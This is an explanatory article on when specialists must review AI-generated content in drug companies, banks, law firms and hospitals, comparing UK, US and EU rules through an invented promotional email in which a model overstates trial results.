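# When must a specialist review AI-generated content? Human oversight and escalation rules in regulated organisations

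## What does human oversight of AI-generated content involve, and who does it?

Human oversight of AI-generated content means arrangements that let people check, correct, stop or refuse what an AI system produces. It matters most in organisations that the law or a professional code holds responsible for what they say, such as drug companies, banks, health insurers, law firms and hospitals. These organisations employed reviewers long before they used language models to draft emails, letters and web pages. Much of what they now call AI oversight is this older review work applied to machine-written text.

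People who are neither doctors nor lawyers do much of the checking of AI-generated content. For some items they call in a specialist, someone whose training or legal status qualifies them to decide a particular kind of question. AI policies usually include a promise that humans will remain in control, but that promise doesn't identify which items need a specialist. Mondaq's *AI-Generated Marketing Content Compliance* reports that most respondents to a poll of a webinar audience had no formal legal review process for AI-generated marketing content or were still working on one.

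### One email, from brief to release

In this invented example, a drug company sells a medicine for hypertension (high blood pressure). According to the approved text, the medicine lowered systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 8 mmHg on average against placebo in a 12-week trial of adults with mild hypertension. A marketing manager writes a brief for an email to doctors and gives it to a language model with the approved text. The model's draft includes the line "lowers blood pressure fast in patients with hypertension".

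| | Approved text | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | No claim; the trial lasted 12 weeks | "fast" |
| Population | Adults with mild hypertension | "patients with hypertension" |
| Size of effect | 8 mmHg systolic, on average | None |
| Comparison | Against placebo | None |

Only "fast" is an outright addition. A trial can show an average difference after 12 weeks without showing how soon the difference appeared. The other changes remove information. "Patients with hypertension" includes people with severe disease, whom the trial did not enrol. Without the 8 mmHg figure, a doctor cannot judge whether the effect is worthwhile, and without the placebo group, nobody can tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The change of tense also turns one trial's finding into a general claim about the medicine.

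The marketing manager, or whoever owns the project, checks the draft first. Dankiewicz, in *Time to Review Your Promotional Review?*, describes US practice and suggests a checklist for this stage: the piece has an item code and date, its references are annotated and accessible, and its spelling and format are correct. The blood-pressure email could pass all of these checks, since its reference is genuine and its spelling is correct. To see the problem, the manager has to compare the new sentence with the approved one.

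The email then goes to medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review, through which drug companies approve promotional and other material before it is used. The medical reviewer, who usually has an advanced degree in medicine, pharmacy or science, is responsible for scientific validity and the data behind each claim. *Medical promotional review* (Gottlieb and Overton, 2024) adds two duties relevant to the email: confirming that the patient population is appropriate, and judging the overall impression the piece leaves, since accurate sentences can still mislead when read together. The regulatory reviewer is responsible for compliance with drug promotion rules and deals with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The legal reviewer advises on wider legal risk, including fraud, kickbacks, copyright and trademarks.

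These responsibilities overlap. Manatt's *Promotional Review Best Practices* has both the legal and the regulatory reviewer check that material stays within the approved label, the official document that sets out what the medicine is for. In pharmaphorum's *Part 2 – Accelerating the Medical, Legal and Regulatory Review*, consultant Smita Kurne has the legal reviewer check superlatives, the medical reviewer check claims against their references, and the regulatory reviewer check claims against the label. Under that division, all three reviewers could have to check the single word "fast".

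Medical reviewers often have another job. Gottlieb and Overton surveyed drug and device companies in the United States and found that the medical director reviewed content at 44% of them, while 15% had a dedicated reviewer. Among those without a dedicated role, 30% spent at least ten hours a week on review. Only 42 of the 556 companies replied, and Gottlieb and Overton both work for a firm that sells review services, so the figures are a rough guide at best, though they fit the general picture that specialist time is the scarce resource.

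After reviewers request changes, someone has to confirm that marketing made them. Dankiewicz assigns this check to a proofreader, which often saves the committee a second review. This works well for a correction such as "restore the approved sentence", but less well when the marketer answers a medical comment with a new paraphrase, because a proofreader can see that the wording has changed but may not be able to tell whether it is true.

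In the United Kingdom, a further step follows under the code of practice of the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), the trade body. The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) administers the code. Under the PMCPA's *Clause 8*, a company may not issue promotional material until one named person has certified (formally approved) the final version. The signatory must be a doctor or a UK-registered pharmacist (or a dentist, for dental products) who did not draw up the material. They certify that they believe it follows the advertising rules, is consistent with the medicine's licence and presents the facts fairly and truthfully.

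The company can send the email once it is certified. In the United States, the regulatory reviewer also submits the material to the FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion. In the UK, a certificate covers only one final form, so the company needs a new one if it rewords the email, and it must recertify even unchanged material at least every two years.

For websites and other dynamic content, the ABPI's *Code of Practice* (2024) does not require companies to certify every possible combination, but the content must meet the code as a standalone item and the company must consider the context in which it appears. This allowance is sensible for blocks of fixed text that a web page shows in varying order, but it is much less clear that it would cover a model that rewrites the blocks. The 2024 code is still current, and the PMCPA expects the main work on any update to take place during 2027.

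### Counterparts in other organisations

At US brokers, including the broking arms of banks, the nearest counterpart to the certifying doctor is a qualified supervisor called a registered principal. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms, requires a principal to approve most retail communications before use. According to Nicholson in *FINRA Proposes Ending Mandatory Pre-Use Review of Retail Communications*, the requirement covers anything that reaches more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. Compliance officers and in-house lawyers work alongside the principal, in roughly the same roles as the regulatory and legal reviewers in a drug company.

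A health insurer divides oversight by subject. A medical director or another clinician is responsible for statements about treatment, and lawyers and compliance staff for statements about cover. Insurers also publish so much health information for the public that *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) uses a language model to help set the order in which people review it.

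In a law firm, the responsible person is normally the lawyer who signs the document or the partner who supervises the matter. In a hospital, it is the clinician who signs the note or discharge letter, with a pharmacist responsible for questions about medicines. In both settings, the person who asks the AI for a draft is often already a specialist, so escalation runs from one specialist to another, such as from a junior doctor to a consultant or from a litigator to a tax lawyer. A policy that only requires review by "a qualified professional" then adds no check, because the person who requested the draft already meets the requirement.

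### Approving, supervising and auditing

One way to oversee an email is to require a reviewer to approve it before it is sent. Writers on AI call this having a human in the loop. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) defines the term to mean that the system cannot proceed until a person takes part, often by authorising the action. Both MLR review and certification work this way.

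Alternatively, the system proceeds by default while a person watches and can step in, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials. The software completes most cases alone and passes a case to a person if it cannot code the report or the seriousness is in doubt. The marketing equivalent would be a system that sends variants of the email while a supervisor monitors them and can halt the campaign.

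A person may also audit a sample of emails after they are sent, comparing each with the approved text. Doctors have already read these emails, so the audit cannot stop them, but it can lead to a correction and show where the process lets errors through. Audits depend on records. The law firm Goodwin, in *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI* (2026), says brokers should keep logs of prompts and outputs and record which model version was used.

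The labels for human oversight are imprecise. Kandikatla and Radeljić add "human in command", meaning ultimate authority over what the system is for. Yet their example, a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a trial, is hard to distinguish from ordinary item-by-item approval. Lazaros and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard terminology and cite a scheme with five positions for the human (in, on, over, under and along the loop). It is safer for a working policy to state what the person does, and when, than to rely on a label.

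FINRA is reconsidering which of these arrangements brokers must use. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), it acknowledged that approval before use presents "significant challenges" for social media and some AI-generated communications, and proposed dropping the blanket requirement. Nicholson reports that firms would instead adopt written procedures based on risk. They could presumably keep advance approval for some material and supervise the rest more loosely. Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September 2026.

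### Reviewing, escalating and being accountable

Human oversight involves review, escalation and accountability, which are often conflated but may fall to different people. Reviewing an item means examining it against a standard. Escalating it means passing it, or a question about it, to a specialist qualified to settle the matter. Being accountable for it means answering for the result if it turns out wrong.

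A marketer who spots the word "fast" in a draft email and deletes it has reviewed the email without escalating it. Forwarding the draft to the medical director with the note "can we say this?" would escalate it and leave the decision to the director. Whether someone is competent to review content depends on what they are checking. Under the ABPI code, a person with proofreading skills may check that a printed leaflet matches the electronic version a signatory has certified, but is unlikely to have the skills to examine market research material.

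A company can be accountable for content that its own staff never certified. When two drug companies promote a medicine together, the ABPI code allows them to agree on a single signatory, but both remain responsible if a complaint follows. Similarly, the PMCPA (2025) says that using AI to support compliance does not absolve a company of its responsibilities, and that AI alone cannot fulfil the certification requirement. The opposite danger is that a company puts a person in the process mainly to have someone to blame. Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning about this "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians take the blame for failures that began inside an opaque system.

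Who must review the blood-pressure email depends on what it claims. If the marketer restores the approved sentence, it may not need a new medical opinion. If marketing wants to keep "fast", a physician or pharmacist has to check whether the trial measured blood pressure in the first days of treatment and what it found. Whether the company may promote the medicine for all patients with hypertension depends on the licence, which is a question for the regulatory reviewer. Under the UK rule, a doctor or pharmacist will sign the final version in any case, but they see it only at the end, possibly in a queue of dozens, and may not know that a colleague hesitated over one word two weeks earlier.

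### What AI changes

These questions are not new. Copywriters were overstating trial results well before 2022. Cory Krasnoff, a lawyer at Uber quoted by Mondaq, argues that the underlying legal risks have hardly changed and that the difference is in speed and volume.

The evidence on content volume is thinner than the industry suggests. Veeva's *Building the Future of MLR with AI* (2025) reports that promotional content grew 29% in the US and 7% worldwide in 2023. Veeva sells the software through which many companies run their reviews, so it has good data but also a reason to stress the problem. AI probably explains little of the growth, since Veeva says drug companies had not yet used it to create content at scale. Veeva also found that the average approval time held steady at 21 days, which seems at odds with the "breaking point" that Holah (2026), writing from another firm that sells review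 services, describes in *From automation to oversight*. The strain may come earlier, since Veeva counts a further 5 to 150 days per item before formal review begins.

Variants are the more distinctive change. Holah describes companies generating many versions and formats from a single core asset. *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Virginia Foley, a compliance executive, on personalised advertisements aimed at particular doctors while regulatory budgets stay flat. The earlier review still has some value if a company reuses an approved block of text word for word, but if a model rephrases the block forty times, no reviewer has read any of the new versions, and each looks familiar enough to skim. Abhi Basu, who runs a business in this field, calls the result "semantic drift" in pharmaphorum's *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR*. He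 offers no measurements, but others do.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with their scientific source texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it dropped a quantifier, changed a past-tense result to the present tense or turned a finding into a recommendation that the source had not made. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in AI summaries of medical articles than in expert-written summaries of the same articles. Asking the model to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more common. However, Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, and the newest systems tested date from March 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The type of error is still relevant, and the blood-pressure email contains an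 example of it.

Such errors are easy to miss. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people research conclusions in different wordings for *Generics in science communication*. Readers took unquantified present-tense claims, such as "statins reduce the risk", to apply more widely than the same findings in the past tense. Laypeople read them more broadly than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them more broadly still. A medically trained reviewer may therefore fill in the missing limits without noticing that the text omits them.

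Careful set-ups produce fewer errors. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) ran a newsletter of AI-written trial summaries for hospital doctors. They gave the model detailed instructions, and a clinician read every summary before it was sent. In 30 summaries from autumn 2025, they found no errors about the patient population. The comparison group was the worst category, with errors in 6.7% of summaries. However, they scored only seven features of each trial, which did not include the speed or size of the effect. They also did not count omissions as errors, so a summary that left out the placebo group would not have been marked wrong for it.

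## What do laws and professional codes already require?

Whether a doctor or pharmacist must see the blood-pressure email depends on where the company sends it. In the UK, one of them must always see it. In the US, no drug-promotion rule requires this, although medical staff often see the material anyway. The EU's AI Act has little bearing on an email like this, and where it does cover published text, a company may label the text as AI-generated instead of having someone review it.

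The most direct official statement about AI-written documents comes from drug manufacturing, where US inspectors found that a firm had used AI to write its procedures.

### Manufacturing documents and the Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including remedies for shingles and genital herpes. The FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, reports that inspectors found insects, filth and leaves in the plant in October 2025, and that the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. The firm told the inspectors that it had used AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction) to create its product specifications, procedures and master production records.

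The firm had not carried out process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the right quality. When the inspectors pointed this out, the firm said it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent's output had never included it.

The FDA treated the failure to review the AI's documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the rules on current good manufacturing practice (CGMP). That paragraph, in the eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, makes a firm's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It does not mention AI, but a specification needs the unit's approval whether a chemist or a language model drafted it. The next paragraph requires the firm to put the unit's responsibilities in writing and follow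 them.

Purolea had already stopped production, so the FDA's demand applies only if the firm starts again and uses AI for CGMP work. In that case, an authorised person from the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This goes further than 211.22(c), which covers procedures and specifications, because it would also cover an agent's suggestion of which supplier to audit next or its summary of a month of complaints. The FDA based this wider demand on the general statutory provision against adulterated drugs.

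A warning letter states the FDA's position towards one firm and does not bind other firms. In May, however, Michael Davis, acting director of the agency's drug centre, made a similar demand of manufacturers in general. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes Davis as saying an "expert" from the quality unit must clear any AI output before anyone acts on it. The letter had asked only for an authorised person, who need not be an expert.

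The article, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, asks how much review this amounts to. It outlines a "reasonable basis" standard, under which staff could review less as their company gathered evidence that its tool was reliable. It suggests that such a standard could encourage innovation, but finds no commitment to it in the FDA's statements. Until the agency commits itself, quality staff who may have to answer for a violation have little reason to review less. The article expresses hope that guidance planned for 2026 will help, and proposes a voluntary programme in which the FDA would assess the tools itself.

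Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes a narrower reading of the warning from Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara. Richardson does not think the FDA objects to firms drafting documents with AI. Richardson thinks the problem was that nobody had reviewed the documents, which were "completely inaccurate", and that nobody at the firm knew enough to see that they were wrong. Richardson also noticed that the FDA looked only at the AI's output, not its inputs, and recommends closed systems in which the firm knows the source material.

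Richardson's reading fits the facts of this case better. It also suggests that a reviewer's knowledge matters at least as much as the hours they spend. Someone at Purolea could have read every page the agent produced and not discovered that process validation was missing, because no page covered it. Only someone who already knew that the law requires validation would have noticed its absence.

The amount of review still matters for errors that appear in the document, but the FDA has not said how much is required. It told Purolea to make sure its documents were accurate and compliant, without saying how. None of this applies to the blood-pressure email, because the email is promotional material and these requirements cover manufacturing.

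### Drug promotion in the UK

For promotional material, the UK code specifies much more exactly who must review it and when. Under Clause 8.1, a doctor or pharmacist must certify the blood-pressure email before release. The company must also send its signatories' names and qualifications in advance to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK medicines regulator, and to the PMCPA.

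Under the ABPI code, companies choosing a signatory should consider product knowledge, relevant experience and seniority. The signatory must know the code in detail but need not specialise in the disease, so a pharmacist who has spent most of their career on skin medicines could certify the email about hypertension.

Certification covers all promotional material, including websites, interactive systems and briefings for sales representatives. It also covers educational material for patients and the public. Other documents, such as press releases and market research, need only be examined by a signatory or an "appropriately qualified person", who need not be a doctor or pharmacist. This lighter check also applies to a company's medical information department when it sends written answers to written questions from the public.

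The code therefore sorts documents mainly by their purpose, and only loosely by how hard they are to judge. An AI-drafted answer to a patient's question about side effects can go out after the lighter check, while a banner advertisement that repeats an approved claim word for word must be reviewed by a doctor or pharmacist. The code is stricter about promotion partly because companies have a motive to exaggerate in it. But a company that copied the code's categories into its AI policy would have its scarcest reviewers checking some of its easiest material.

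The signatory must examine the final form, but Clause 8 does not specify what this involves. The certificate is the same whether the signatory opens every reference or relies on the medical reviewer's notes.

In June 2025, the PMCPA stated that AI alone cannot fulfil this requirement. That leaves room for software that compares claims with references, provided a signatory still examines the final version. The PMCPA also expects companies to have policies and training and to carry out a risk assessment, and it refers them to an industry toolkit of voluntary principles. If someone complains about material that involved the use of AI, the panel may consider the company's AI governance. A written escalation rule could therefore help a company defend itself, even though the code doesn't require one.

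Under Clause 8, the signatory must not be the person responsible for developing or drawing up the material, but the clause does not specify what counts as drawing up when someone prompts an AI to write the draft. A company doctor who writes the prompt and tidies the output has probably drawn up the email and so cannot certify it. It is less clear whether a doctor who rewrites two lines of a marketer's AI draft has done so. A company that uses its few doctors both to improve drafts and to certify them would benefit from deciding this in advance.

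The PMCPA has promised further AI guidance as required. According to the PMCPA, its 2026 consultation concerned the authority's own constitution and procedure, not AI guidance. Responses were due by 21 September.

### Drug promotion in the US

The FDA's advertising regulations limit what promotional material may claim, but they do not specify who in the company must read it first. Companies create their own medical, legal and regulatory committees to stay within those limits, and each company can decide which items the medical member sees.

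The FDA also has no guideline on using AI in promotion, Jason Cober told a conference in March 2026. Cober spent eight years as a lead project manager in the agency's promotion office. According to Eglovitch, he said that companies have to infer what the agency is thinking. They can draw on the FDA's untitled letters, which are its milder notices of violation, and Cober had used AI to look for trends in 84 recent ones. These letters can show a company which claims the FDA objects to, but they are a poor guide to who should have caught those claims.

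The FDA's publications since then cover related subjects. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on the risks and promise of generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). The FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists principles of good AI practice from January 2026, but these concern developing medicines, not promoting them.

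The nearest document is the FDA's final guidance of 20 October 2026 on software, such as mobile apps, that drug companies distribute for use with their medicines. Legal 500's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-related Software* (2026) explains that the FDA treats anything such software shows a patient, caregiver or practitioner about the medicine as labelling. If the output is promotional, the company must submit it to the agency when it is first released, along with any later updates. It is unclear how a company would do this for a chatbot that writes a new answer each time. Legal 500 suggests that drug companies use their contracts with app developers to settle who should review the content.

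### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, "Human oversight", applies only to high-risk systems, but company policies often borrow its language. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

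A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it is used for a purpose on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of health insurance. The list does not include drafting marketing text, such as a bank's newsletter. A single system that both scores a credit application and drafts the refusal letter is harder to classify. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

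The high-risk duties in the EU AI Act do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July. The compliance vendor Kertos gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

The same regulation loosened a duty that does apply to an ordinary marketing department. Organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the amendment, the European Union asks them to take measures to support the development of staff AI literacy, which is easier to satisfy.

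Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) observe in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* that Article 14 gives no detailed guidance on how people should oversee high-risk systems. They imagine a clinic that adopts an accurate diagnostic system, reduces its doctors to checking the suggestions, and gives each doctor more patients because checking is quick. The doctors would still formally oversee the system, but most would probably accept whatever it suggests.

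Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. EU legislators evidently could have set a number of reviewers and a fixed point of review for other uses too, but chose not to.

### Review as an alternative to a label

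Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers more everyday content. An organisation that publishes text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose any use of AI to generate or alter the text. Disclosure is not required if the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement about its subject. Reviewers must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not qualify. In one of the Commission's examples of inadequate review, one AI system writes an article, another edits it, and a human editor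 then glances over the grammar.

If AI changes the substance of a text after sign-off, the exception no longer applies, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood also stresses in its *EU AI Act update*. For example, if a doctor approves a web page and a model then rewrites its claims for six audiences, the organisation has six unreviewed pages. The UK code has a similar effect, because a certificate covers only the final form that the signatory examined. Any company using AI to produce variants, whichever country it works in, should probably start by assuming that approval of the original does not cover them.

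The European Commission is less definite about who has relevant knowledge. It accepts a listed company's sustainability report as reviewed if professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, have examined it. A compliance officer may know the reporting rules well but very little about measuring emissions. An article comparing how diets affect a disease also falls within the rule, but its reviewer could presumably be a doctor, a dietitian or an experienced medical journalist.

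Public interest is a broad category that includes public health, consumer safety and economic or scientific developments open to debate. A German health insurer's web page about high blood pressure would fall within it. DLA Piper (2026) cites a financial firm whose AI publishes market commentary on investment issues of public interest without substantive editorial review. The Commission excludes a consultant's compliance advice to a client, and a law firm's letter of advice seems to fall outside the category for the same reason.

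The Commission places advertisements and product descriptions outside the rule unless they include claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The blood-pressure email makes a health claim, but it is less clear that the company "publishes" it. Text counts as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, and private professional correspondence does not count. A mailing to 20,000 doctors doesn't clearly fit either description.

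The duty to disclose also depends on who controls the AI. A company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI does not itself have to make the disclosure. The ABPI is stricter and holds drug companies accountable for what their third-party providers do.

All of this rests on non-binding guidelines, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Organisations can also sign a voluntary code of practice. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that signatories commit to having policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to ensuring that someone holds editorial responsibility.

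Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, an organisation can label its health information as AI-generated instead of reviewing it. Many companies will not want that label, which gives them a reason to review. The label does not excuse errors under other laws, such as those on medicines or misleading advertising.

California has a similar rule for hospitals and doctors' practices. AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, applies when they use generative AI to write to patients about clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed it. The law doesn't cover appointment reminders, bills or messages from drug companies.

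AB 3030 does not define review or require the reviewer to specialise in the message's subject. As worded, it would allow a physiotherapist to clear a message about chemotherapy, though other rules on professional practice might prevent this. A hospital could also comply by reviewing any tenth of its messages and labelling the rest.

### Brokers and lawyers in the US

Brokers have less freedom for now, because FINRA's Rule 2210 requires a registered principal to approve retail communications before their first use or filing with FINRA, whichever is earlier. The firm must record who approved each one and when. The content must be fair and balanced, without exaggerated or misleading claims, but the rule does not prescribe how the principal should check it.

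Firms do not need to give advance approval to posts in interactive online forums, or to retail material that neither makes a financial recommendation nor promotes the firm's products or services. They supervise both in the same way as their correspondence. If FINRA adopts the change it proposed in 2026, firms will have to decide for themselves in more cases whether material needs advance approval.

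Rule 2220 is more specific because it matches a subject to a particular specialist. It requires a registered options principal, who has a separate qualification, to approve retail communications about options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a set price) in advance. This trigger is easy to apply because a marketer can usually tell that a draft discusses options without understanding how they work, whereas there is no equally simple test for whether a draft overstates a clinical trial's results.

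For lawyers, the American Bar Association (ABA) has answered the question raised by Purolea more fully. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the profession's model rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because the states set the binding rules. Under the opinion, a lawyer who relies on AI output without appropriate checking may breach the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task.

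In its example, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer has already read a smaller set and found the tool's summaries accurate, they may not need to read all the rest. Before submitting anything to a court, however, the lawyer must review the analysis and the citations. Courts have enforced this duty against lawyers who cited invented cases.

This is close to the sliding scale that the Epstein Becker Green lawyers would like from the FDA. Its weakness is that a test on fifty ordinary contracts shows only that the tool can handle ordinary contracts. The expensive mistake may well be in an unusual contract, and the sample may have included none like it.

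The ABA's model rules also allow a lawyer who lacks expertise in a field to bring in a colleague who has it, so a litigator can pass an AI-drafted paragraph on tax to a tax lawyer. But the litigator first has to recognise that the paragraph raises a tax question they can't answer. The firm Purolea is an example of how badly this step can fail when the person reading the output doesn't know the field.

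### How far the rules go

Six of the seven rules in the table below identify a responsible person or unit, although two of those six apply only if the organisation chooses review instead of a label. The seventh, Article 14, lets the organisation choose the people. Only Article 50(4) has an official definition of adequate review, and that definition is not binding. The ABA gives a worked example. The remaining rules require someone to approve, examine or read the text, and some also set a standard that the text must meet.

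Three of the seven rules require a particular kind of reviewer for particular kinds of document. Manufacturing specifications go to the quality unit, UK promotional material to a doctor or pharmacist, and retail investment communications to a principal. The UK rule therefore determines who signs the blood-pressure email there. However, none of the seven requires the marketing manager to ask the medical director about the word "fast" in a first draft, and knowing who signs the email doesn't much help the manager decide whether to ask.

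| Rule | Who reviews | What, and when | What counts as review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug manufacturing, 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Quality control unit | Procedures and specifications that affect the drug; no timing in the paragraph | Approval or rejection; no method |
| UK drug promotion, Clause 8.1 | Doctor or pharmacist (dentist for dental products) who did not draft it | All promotional material, in final form, before issue | Examination and a signed statement of belief |
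| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People chosen by the organisation | High-risk systems while in use, from December 2027 at the earliest | Ability to understand, override and stop the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | People with relevant knowledge, or a responsible editor | AI text on matters of public interest, before publication, unless labelled | Examination of substance, with fact-checking as a minimum |
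| California AB 3030 | Any licensed or certified healthcare provider | AI-written clinical messages to patients, unless labelled | Reading and review; no definition |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Registered principal | Most retail communications, before use or filing | Approval against content standards; no method |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyer using the output | AI output, before relying on it or filing it | Checking suited to the tool and the task |

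## Why does a principle such as "human control" not settle a particular case?

Where the law leaves a gap, many companies adopt a principle. A drug company may promise in its AI policy that "humans remain in control of AI-generated content". A principle-level policy like this states a general commitment but doesn't specify what to do with a given item. The marketing manager with the blood-pressure email needs a case-level judgement, a decision about that one item. Even a manager who fully agrees with the policy can't tell from it whether a doctor has to see the word "fast" before the draft goes any further.

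### Two industry principles

The International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), the drug industry's global trade body, includes a principle called "Human Control" in its *Artificial intelligence (“AI”) ethics principles* (2022). Under this principle, member companies should deploy AI with "an appropriate level of human control and oversight", based on the risk to individuals. They should not give AI complete autonomy in making decisions where it could have a direct and significant impact on people.

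This wording is hard to apply to the email. The email affects patients only through their doctors, so a company could call the impact indirect. It could also argue that a claim which changes what doctors prescribe is about as direct as marketing can be. A single human click would be enough to avoid "complete autonomy". IFPMA also relies on company policies, alongside the law, to define which uses pose a higher risk to patients. If a company copies the IFPMA wording into its own policy, its staff must match oversight to risk using a policy that was supposed to define the risk but doesn't.

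The UK Advertising Association's voluntary *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) is more detailed. It calls for human oversight before publication that is "proportionate to potential consumer harm". It also groups content judged to have similar risks into tiers, and everything in a tier gets the same level of review. Healthcare content is high risk, and so is content that makes claims about health, safety or efficacy. The blood-pressure email would be in the top tier on both counts, although the guide focuses more on consumers than on doctors.

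The top tier is less clear, because the guide describes it in three ways. The table of tiers says high-risk content "requires" approval by a senior executive and several stages of review. The principle on human oversight lists these as measures that a company "could include". An annex that grades practice as minimum, better and best gives human review as the minimum and includes multi-stage review only under "best". A company that had one person read the email could therefore say it met the annex's minimum, although a critic could point to the table and say it had skipped a requirement.

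A senior reviewer may also lack the right knowledge. A chief marketing officer, for example, may know no more than the manager about what a 12-week trial can show. The Advertising Association mentions expert review but does not say what the reviewer should be an expert in.

### Four procedures for one email

Suppose the policy promises only that humans remain in control. At least four procedures would keep that promise.

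| Procedure | What happens to "fast" |
|---|---|
| The marketing manager approves every email | It goes out unless the manager doubts it |
| A physician approves every email | A physician reads it before release |
| A physician sees only the drafts that the manager flags | A physician reads it only if the manager already suspects it |
| Emails go out at once and a physician audits a sample each month | Doctors read it first, and a physician may read it weeks later |

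These procedures are incompatible, because an employee who sends the email with only the manager's approval would break a rule requiring a physician's approval. But a company using any of them could truthfully say that humans were in control.

The differences matter a good deal for the email. If the auditor picks 5% of emails at random, a single faulty email has a 95% chance of going unchecked. If a model has used the word "fast" in forty variants, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is about 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The audit would then probably uncover the pattern, but only after the doctors had read the emails.

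Of these four options, only a physician's approval of every email could meet the UK certification rule by itself, because the other three let some emails go out without a doctor's or pharmacist's signature. The rule doesn't settle whether the manager should consult a physician about the first draft. US drug-promotion rules do not rule out any of the four.

To choose between the procedures, a company has to decide several things that the phrase "human control" leaves out. It has to decide what counts as "AI-generated content", which might mean the original email, each of its forty variants, or an email that a person wrote and a model shortened. It also has to decide which specialist should look, since the medical and regulatory reviewers would answer different questions about this email. The word "human" covers both reviewers and the manager, so it does not identify who should do the review.

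The specialist also needs to know how thoroughly to check the draft. Reading it takes a minute and would arguably satisfy the policy, but to answer the question about "fast", they would have to open the trial report and find out when the investigators first measured blood pressure. The manager may be fairly confident that the word is harmless because colleagues use it all the time, but the policy provides no threshold or other way to decide whether 80% confidence is enough to skip the doctor.

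Finally, the company has other commitments, such as working quickly and giving people the information they need. For the blood-pressure email the conflict is mild, because a three-day wait does little harm to the company and almost none to patients. The conflict is worse if, on a Friday evening, AI drafts a reply to a patient who asks what to do about a missed dose. Holding the reply until a pharmacist returns on Monday would protect the patient from a wrong answer, but it could also leave them without a correct one all weekend. The Advertising Association does rank two of its aims: "Preventing harm takes precedence over efficiency gains." That ranking would settle the case of the email but not that of the missed dose, because the patient could be harmed whether the company sends the reply or holds it.

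### Why general words run out

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the classic account of such gaps, using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle or a pair of roller skates is one. A general term has familiar cases that nobody disputes, and other cases that share only some of their features. Hart called this the "open texture" of general language in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Whoever applies the rule to one of the less familiar cases has to choose whether it is close enough to the familiar ones.

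Some cases of "human control" are undisputed. A physician who checks every claim in an email and can stop it from being sent is in control of it, while nobody is in control if a model writes and sends emails unwatched. A manager who skims forty variants in a morning is harder to classify. Like the physician, the manager looks at the text and could refuse it. Whether that is enough is a choice, because the meaning of the word "control" doesn't settle it.

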